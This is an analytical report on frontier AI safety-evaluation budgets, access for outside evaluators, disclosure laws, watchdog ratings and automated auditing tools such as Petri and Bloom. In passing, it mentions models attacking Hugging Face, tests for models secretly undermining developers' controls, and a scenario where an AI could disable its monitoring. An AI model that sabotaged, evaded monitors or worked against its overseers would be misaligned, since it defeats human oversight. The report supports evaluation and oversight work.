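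According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack first had two days on site, and two later invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

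This affects some of their findings more than others. If a researcher read the message an agent pointed to, the finding could be as reliable as any other. But an agent may have missed an important message, so the absence of a finding is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. With more days on site, the researchers could have checked more of the agents' work themselves.

Readers should check whether testers found no problem or could not tell, because a developer may be tempted to quote either as a clean result.

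### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. The agreements differ a good deal:

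| | Time and staff | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | To check | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | To check |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
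| Goodfire | To check | Monitor and debug training runs | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team is large for external evaluation. If all six people work full time for four months, they will spend roughly 500 person-days on the work. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 person-days on site.

Apollo's terms are generous in some respects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, its team will get relevant code and data and records of training runs, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

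thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

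This rule matters for evaluation budgets because much of what an outsider would want to know is the kind of thing employees mention in conversation. An engineer might tell Apollo that a test got three days instead of ten. Unless Apollo found a schedule or log to support this, OpenAI could keep the figure out of the report, and readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

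Transluce's project is the most likely to reveal something about the quality of OpenAI's internal testing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and it will publish a list of its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. That list would be useful even if the rest of the report were heavily redacted.

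The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. The public may not learn about a problem with a model unless OpenAI releases that model. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

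Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to thezvi, it would include information on how evaluation results affect model release decisions. If that information came with dates, Transluce could learn whether results had arrived in time to affect those decisions, which system cards rarely show.

METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled its scope. Goodfire's project is the least like an external evaluation, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

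### Employee-level access

On 12 September, two months before these agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

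Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. One of those two, Apollo, must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who aren't on an approved list. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find what they have overlooked. Her objection is strong where testing time is concerned, because the people who ran a rushed test are best placed to describe it, and OpenAI chooses which of them the evaluators can meet.

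thezvi makes a different objection, that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could spend months searching a training run for misbehaviour without learning whether the company had skipped a test its framework requires.

Mother Jones questions whether the assessments are independent at all, because OpenAI has so much control over what the evaluators see and whom they meet. Its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the magazine's criticisms. The complaint that OpenAI can approve the members of some research teams is weaker, because Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening among the security measures that other industries routinely use.

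Some of the criticism comes from people who recently worked at OpenAI. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company had fired. During his last week, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. He may have a grievance, and he left before OpenAI announced the final terms, but he saw the negotiations firsthand.

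OpenAI says embedded evaluation is new and has no standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list. This defence has some merit, since a six-week pilot can reveal practical problems before a company opens its systems further. But while the pilot does increase outside access, it falls well short of what Altman pledged. He hadn't described his promise as a distant goal, and OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it, linking the programme instead to a voluntary accord the company had signed at the White House.

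By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about what their agreement covered. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can request more.

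They may disagree less about the facts than about what comes next. Both describe access centred on one training run, and Chen's word "initial" suggests more could follow. But Apollo is supposed to assess four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Records from part of one training run couldn't settle that claim. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how firm the limit is.

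If Apollo reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion, that will be evidence about its access, not about how much testing OpenAI did. The four months would also look much less impressive, because having plenty of time doesn't make up for the six people not having the records they need to examine.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's pledge came first and is broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to host outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, which would avoid one weakness of OpenAI's short pilots. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators could enter Anthropic's offices, use its systems and see its internal risk assessments. They could publish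 their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

These terms would let an evaluator check much of what outsiders now have to infer. An evaluator with access to internal risk assessments could find out when a test began, how many people worked on it, and whether its results reached managers before they approved a release. Whether the evaluator could publish those details would depend on how Anthropic interpreted the restrictions.

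It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out the promise. In mid-November, NPR still described Anthropic's programme as something the company had said it would set up. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that month, has a section on voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company had given METR temporary access to its internal models in February and March, but that was six months before the pledge.

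Before counting the promise as an increase in safety effort, an outsider should look for who the evaluators are, when they started, what they can see, and who can stop them from publishing it. Apollo and Transluce have published this kind of detail about their work at OpenAI.

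## What laws, filings and watchdog ratings reveal

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a voluntary promise. Laws and stock market rules are harder to escape, and several now require developers to put safety information on record. For evaluation budgets, it matters whether a rule requires developers to give testing adequate resources, whether they must disclose those resources, who receives the information, and who can check it.

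| Instrument | Adequate testing resources required? | Disclosure of those resources required? | Who receives the information | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | In part | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | The Commission |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, only test results and the role of outside evaluators | The public; a state emergency office for risks from internal use | The state attorney general |
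| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | The public and a state office | The state |
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls | No legal duty | Up to each company | An external auditor |
| US share prospectus | No | Only if investors would consider it important | The public | The securities regulator; accountants, for the financial statements |

### The EU's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can show they comply with the act by signing the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

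The safety chapter is the closest thing in law to a minimum evaluation budget. Signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse tests, as well as suitable staff and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a mature test or a smaller risk. Anyone alleging a breach should quote the exact wording, since the case could depend on it.

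A developer that cut its testing window from 40 business days to 20 would still match the code's example, but one that went from 20 to 10 would have to explain why 10 was adequate. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 don't prove a breach, because OpenAI's own staff may have tested the same risk for longer. The code also asks for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer searched properly and found nobody qualified.

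Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, including how they evaluated it. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risks. Officials there may therefore know far more than outsiders about a testing window.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official could therefore request the test schedules for two successive models and compare them. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date, so an employee could tell the Commission which schedules to request.

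### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A three-week delay in publishing, like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now lead to a fine.

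The law doesn't set a minimum for testing time, staff or computing power, and a developer can comply without disclosing any of them. It also doesn't require an independent audit. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic publicly opposed that bill and endorsed the much weaker SB 53.

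SB 53 mainly makes some of a company's own promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A two-week test could violate a framework that promised four weeks of testing, but if the framework promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to argue about what was appropriate.

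This gives developers a reason to promise less. thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. Calvin says the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices he said Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a model. Outsiders still need to check which of the two documents contains a particular testing promise before they allege a violation.

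The law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI removed its requirement to test fine-tuned models. If it had done so in 2026, it would probably have had to explain why. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. A company that falsely claimed to have doubled its dangerous-capability testing might be breaking the law, though outsiders would need help from the state or an employee to prove it.

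SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't protect leaks to reporters, and an employee who knows only that a test took three days instead of ten might not know whether that is a violation.

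### One complaint under the law

In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the coding model as having High hacking capability. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

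OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High hacking capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that this model didn't have that ability.

The Midas Project could make this complaint without inside information because OpenAI had published both the promise and the model's capability level. A complaint about testing time would be much harder to bring, because the framework would have to promise a testing period and the group would have to know when testing began. OpenAI's defence also relied partly on its own evaluation of the model's autonomy, so an outsider could not fully judge the complaint without knowing how good that evaluation was.

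### New York, Illinois and a possible federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and be transparent about each model but setting no fixed testing budget. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require an independent audit or include whistleblower protection, so staff must rely on the state's general employment law.

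The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses three state laws as background for its ratings, including Illinois' SB 315. All three are in force or due to take effect. The final text of SB 315 is the place to check when it takes effect and whether it requires audits or protects staff. If it does require audits, the most important detail is the standard auditors apply. Auditors who only check whether a developer followed its own framework could approve a halving of testing time, as long as the framework didn't specify a length. If they had to judge whether the testing was adequate, they would at least have a reason to ask for the schedule.

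State laws may not last in their present form. thezvi reports that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of them. If the law changes, a developer's model reports may differ from year to year because it had to publish different information, even if its testing stayed the same.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily signed the accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not a law, and nobody can enforce it in court.

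The auditor could still be useful if the company let it compare testing schedules with release decisions and publish the findings. But another signatory could give its auditor a much narrower job, so having an auditor is not evidence that anyone has examined a company's evaluation budget. Outsiders should ask for the auditor's terms, as they would with an embedded evaluator.

### Anthropic's prospectus

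A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes its finances and main business risks. Investors can sue over important falsehoods in it, so it is stronger evidence than a blog post. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November.

Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on Reuters' reading of the draft. About 80 of the main text's 261 pages were about risks. Anthropic warned that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. It also told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

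These admissions are evidence of pressure on the evaluation budget. Releases overlap, so testers may have several models to examine at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that money and staff for safety are limited. But a developer that had doubled its testing could face the same pressures.

The later versions added a great deal, mostly about finance. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amendment brought the accounts up to 30 September. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that it filled in most of the missing financial information but left several blanks. Neither source establishes that Anthropic added a figure for safety research or evaluation. A reader should search the latest version for such a figure before citing the draft's omission as a fact about the final prospectus.

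The National Law Review compares companies' successive drafts to find changes that may have followed questions from the regulator. Outsiders could compare passages about safety in the same way. A deleted promise or a new warning would be worth investigating, though companies also change drafts for ordinary business reasons.

The amendment contains one important safety change, a new warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo notes that this could trigger extra safety rules. If it does, outsiders can check Anthropic's later reports for new tests and, if they find none, ask the company why.

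The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay suggests that the company was willing to slow development out of caution, but not necessarily that it did more testing.

### Where testing disappears in the accounts

The prospectus gives outsiders better figures for some of the totals they need. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, about 30% more than the $9.7 billion in Epoch AI's earlier breakdown, though the two may count some costs differently. thezvi takes a headcount of about 5,300 from the public filing. Outsiders still can't calculate safety evaluation's share of either total, because they lack a figure for safety evaluation itself.

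Anthropic's main cost categories don't show how much it spends on safety evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists them as cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Research and development consists mostly of computing power for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic manages its computing power as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how much goes to training and how much to research. The cost of running a test would probably be in the same category as the cost of training, as in Epoch AI's breakdown.

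Even a large cut in testing would not show in a category that size. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on computing power for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If evaluation cost $100 million of the earlier total and the company halved it, the later total would be only $50 million, or less than 1%, lower than without the cut, and the category would still have grown almost fivefold.

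Changes in the price of computing power also make it hard to tell from a budget how much testing a developer can do. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic attributes $5 billion of its costs that quarter to computing power rented at short notice, which it says is significantly more expensive. If a developer's evaluators paid 50% more for each chip-hour, they could run a third fewer tests on the same budget, and 20% fewer even if their budget rose by 20%.

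From 2027, new US accounting rules will require public companies to break down their expenses by type, such as staff pay and depreciation. The breakdown won't show how much a company spends on safety evaluation, because it won't separate an evaluator's salary from that of an engineer who trains models.

### What a useful line item would contain

A developer could add one line to its annual report without revealing how any test works. An invented example might look like this:

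| Safety evaluation of new models | Previous year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $120 million | $150 million |
| Staff-years | 100 | 90 |
| Chip-hours | 20 million | 24 million |
| Payments to external evaluators | $5 million | $8 million |
| Major models tested | 4 | 6 |

A note would have to define what counts as safety evaluation and, if the definition changed, recalculate the previous year's figures to match. In this example, total spending rose by 25%, but spending per major model fell from $30 million to $25 million, staff time per model from 25 person-years to 15, and chip-hours per model by a fifth. An investor might welcome the higher total, while someone concerned about safety would ask what had made up for the reduction in staff time.

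Companies have reasons to avoid such a line. Lansing quotes Anthropic's warning that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than its less transparent competitors. This is a plausible reason for one company not to disclose voluntarily, but also a reason to require the same figures from every company.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports Amodei's pledge to pace training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly financial reports, so outsiders can regularly compare the pledge with what the company discloses. Unless those reports list evaluation separately, however, they will show broader costs but not how much Anthropic spends on testing.

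### How the AI Safety Index grades testing

Watchdog groups try to turn scattered disclosures into scores. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence until 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

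The area closest to evaluation is Risk Assessment. Its six indicators are:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how openly the developer describes its elicitation
- controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm
- independent review of the developer's evaluations
- external testing before release
- rewards for people who find flaws

OpenAI led this area because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of external testers, but it received only a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four failed. OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, so someone looking only at that grade could easily miss that it led on testing.

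These grades are most useful for finding tests that are missing altogether. The institute criticised xAI for publishing no data on AI research abilities and for having no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model broadly, instead of afterwards. Outsiders can check later reports to see whether either company has made these changes.

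The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official statements are true. It also can't easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it, so a developer could raise its grade by publishing tests it already runs.

### How the framework study produces percentages

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, rates what companies have promised. SaferAI's staff scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They explained each of the 780 scores and quoted the framework. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

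A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% in the category for analysing and evaluating risk, where the median score was 17%. These percentages measure how closely a developer's written promises match SaferAI's standard, not how much of the necessary testing it did.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which bears directly on testing time. The account of GPT-4's testing suggests that such an open-ended search may take weeks, even with experienced staff. A framework that commits a developer only to a fixed list of tests gives it no reason to set those weeks aside. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to notice if that time were cut from the schedule.

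### Whether a halving would change the scores

Neither rating uses the number of days, staff hours or chip-hours as an indicator of its own. Most changes in an evaluation budget would therefore affect the scores only indirectly:

| What the developer does | Effect on the AI Safety Index | Effect on the framework study |
|---|---|---|
| Halves internal testing time but reports the same tests | Probably none | None |
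| Halves external testers' time and says so | A lower grade if reviewers consider the access less meaningful | None |
| Stops running a whole category of tests | Probably a lower grade | None if the framework stays the same |
| Deletes a testing promise but keeps testing | Possibly a lower grade for its framework | A lower score if one of the 65 criteria covers the promise |
| Doubles testing time without publishing it | None | None |

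Even if reviewers noticed a cut in testing, a company's overall score might barely change. If they all lowered its Risk Assessment grade from C+ to C, a drop of 0.3 points, the overall score would fall by 0.05, because Risk Assessment is one of six areas. OpenAI would go from 2.28 to 2.23 and keep its C. Google DeepMind would go from 2.01 to 1.96 and lose its C, which corresponds to 2.0.

The scores can also be out of date. The index appears twice a year, so a reduction in July 2026 could not affect the scores before the next edition, and by then people might have been using the model for months. The framework study dates from December 2025 and doesn't cover later revisions. Grades can also change because the reviewers or indicators have changed, and the latest index had one new reviewer and two new indicators.

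The evidence behind the index is more useful than the grades. The institute publishes the companies' survey answers in full, including those to six questions about external testing before release. A reader can compare a developer's answers across editions and ask about any evaluator, test or access period missing from the later one.

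## Checking the claim that automation makes testing cheaper and better

An outsider couldn't tell from any of these ratings whether a developer that halved its testing time had found a faster way to do the same work. OpenAI made roughly that claim in 2025, when its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. The claim is plausible, and researchers outside the company have also saved a lot of time by automating tests. Whether automated testing is as good depends largely on how accurately software grades the results and how many of those results people read.

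### The developers' case

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company wanted more automation because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up.

The framework describes two kinds of capability test. Scalable evaluations are automated and measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Deep dives are slower and can include expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. Every model the framework covers must undergo the automated tests before release, and periodic deep dives check that those tests measure the right things.

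This is still the official approach. In 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to explain how it meets new legal requirements, says the two documents together describe the company's practices. One simulation for GPT-6 Astra included 54,000 automated tasks, which gives some idea of the scale.

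Automation's most obvious advantage is speed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), an academic project, ran tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Its shared software also removed common bugs. Running 10,000 one-hour tasks one after another would take a developer 417 days, but 500 machines could finish them in 20 hours.

Automation also makes it possible to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 conversations. An expert who holds 50 conversations has a 5% chance of seeing it, while 10,000 automated conversations are almost certain to include it.

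Automated tests can also start early. Staff can run the same tests on every checkpoint and watch a capability develop, so they may already have months of useful results when a two-week testing window begins.

But OpenAI's framework also lets the company skip the slower work. If a model scores below the warning levels on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. Outsiders should therefore ask when experts last validated each automated test, and on which model. If the last deep dive was a year ago, newer models may pass or fail the test for different reasons than the model the experts studied.

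### How an automated audit works

It is fairly easy to automate a hacking task that ends with the model finding a hidden password, because a program can check the answer. Testing a model's conduct is harder, since someone has to invent a situation, play the other people in it and judge what the model did. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that hands most of this to other AI models. It works like this:

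1. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. In one example, an AI system at a hospital discovers that administrators will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments, and that it could switch off their monitoring.
2. An "auditor" model sets the scene. It writes the tested model's instructions and makes up the files, tools and messages.
3. The auditor talks to the tested model over many turns. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
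4. A "judge" model picks out the important passages, summarises the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If the situation was unrealistic, they rewrite the description and start again.

Anthropic reports that its researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri a few months later in about 15 minutes. The comparison slightly overstates the time Petri saves, because by then the researchers knew exactly what they wanted.

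Petri is for finding problems, while the tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how common they are. A model first studies a researcher's description of one behaviour, such as sabotage. It then writes many scenarios that might provoke the behaviour and plays them out with the tested model, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

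In a few days, Gupta and colleagues designed and generated tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. This produced 300 transcripts for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take one person about three years of full-time work.

Anthropic has used Petri to test every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since added Bloom to Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

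Both tools still need human ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying ones that people had written. The number of runs can therefore overstate how much a test covers. The second version of Petri came with 181 scenario descriptions. If a developer used them for 200,000 runs, it would run each one about 1,100 times and still learn nothing about a danger that none of them included.

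### How well the judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next with 0.75. Opus and the human scorers agreed most on the clearest cases, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in the few large disagreements.

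That is a good result, but the test was small. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or three to four each, so the overall figure could be high even if the judge scores one behaviour badly. Even for all 40, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the Claude judges probably did well partly because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using those models' mistakes.

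A rank correlation can also hide an error that matters a great deal for safety. If a judge scored every transcript exactly two points lower than a person would, the order would still be right and the correlation would be perfect. But a transcript that deserved an 8 would get a 6, and a developer that counted only scores of 7 or more would miss it. The share of bad transcripts that the judge misses is a much more useful figure for an outsider.

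In the other main check of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviors and tested whether Bloom could tell them from the same models without the instructions. It could for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so Bloom had probably measured that correctly too. Still, a model instructed to behave oddly is probably easier to catch than one that misbehaves rarely or tries to hide it.

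The results also depend on which model conducts the test. One quirk made a model grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the quirky and ordinary models' scores differed by about one point, compared with about six when other models conducted them. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

Petri's judges are also inconsistent. In early experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini also tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than the other judges did, although it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. This is a reason to be careful when a developer uses its own models to grade its own models. Anthropic itself warns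 that Petri is "not a substitute for careful human review" and advises researchers to check the judge against transcripts they have read themselves.

The developers' point about exact repetition applies only to some automated tests. A fixed list of questions can be repeated exactly, but Bloom usually writes new scenarios and adapts to the tested model's answers. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's overall results were mostly stable when they repeated a test. But the ranking of four Claude models changed considerably when they altered how much reasoning the model running the test did. A developer that compares a new model with an old one should therefore publish that setting.

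### The cost of a larger test

A simple formula separates the costs that automation reduces from those it can increase:

total cost = building cost + (runs × cost per run) + (flagged cases × review time × reviewers' hourly pay)

Suppose each run costs $5, the judge flags 1% of runs for a person to read, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each flagged case. Four reviewers working 40 hours a week have a total of 160 hours a week.

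| | 10,000 runs | 200,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the runs | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Flagged cases | 100 | 2,000 |
| Review time | 33 hours | 667 hours |
| Share of flagged cases four people can read in a week | 100% | 24% |

If the test cost $200,000 to build and reviewers earn $100 an hour, the average cost per run falls from about $25 to about $6. The developer could fairly call that cheaper testing. Human review makes up only about 5% of the larger test's cost, so it would be easy to overlook in a budget. But the review takes the team more than four weeks, while the computers might have finished in a day.

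The developer could hire more people, but it would need 17 reviewers to read all 2,000 flagged cases in a week. It could also wait, or start reading earlier. It would be cheaper to make the judge less sensitive, so that it flagged only 480 cases. The reviewers would then read every flagged case, and the developer could truthfully report a 100% review rate, but nobody would read the other 1,520. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious if the review rate rises while the share of runs that the judge flags falls.

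The larger test is better at finding rare problems even with too few reviewers. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 50,000 runs, and the judge flags 85% of such cases. The table below gives the chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them within the week, if reviewers choose flagged cases at random.

| | Chance that a person sees the problem |
|---|---|
| 10,000 runs, all flagged cases read | 16% |
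| 200,000 runs, 24% of flagged cases read | 56% |
| 200,000 runs, all flagged cases read | 97% |

The developer paid for a test that could have found the problem 97% of the time, but a shortage of reviewers reduced that to 56%. Reviewers can improve on this by reading the highest-scoring cases first, if the judge ranks the worst cases near the top.

### More results than staff could follow

OpenAI seems to have had this kind of problem in 2026. According to a Reuters report that The Standard carried that August, OpenAI had often run several evaluations at once until its models attacked Hugging Face in July. The tests ran so quickly and produced so much data that employees struggled to keep up.

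This is evidence that OpenAI had too little supervision for the amount of testing it did. It doesn't show that OpenAI ran too few tests, and if anything suggests the opposite. An outsider who counted only runs or computing power would have thought the company's evaluation budget was impressive. Reuters didn't report how many results the tests flagged or how many people read them, so we can't tell what share went unread.

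Delayed review also matters more in some tests than in others. If a model only answers questions, staff can read its answers a month later and lose little except time. If an agent can run programs and use networks, a person or a monitoring program has to watch it during the test, because it may cause harm before anyone reads the transcript. For these tests, a developer should report the amount of live supervision separately from the number of transcripts people read afterwards.

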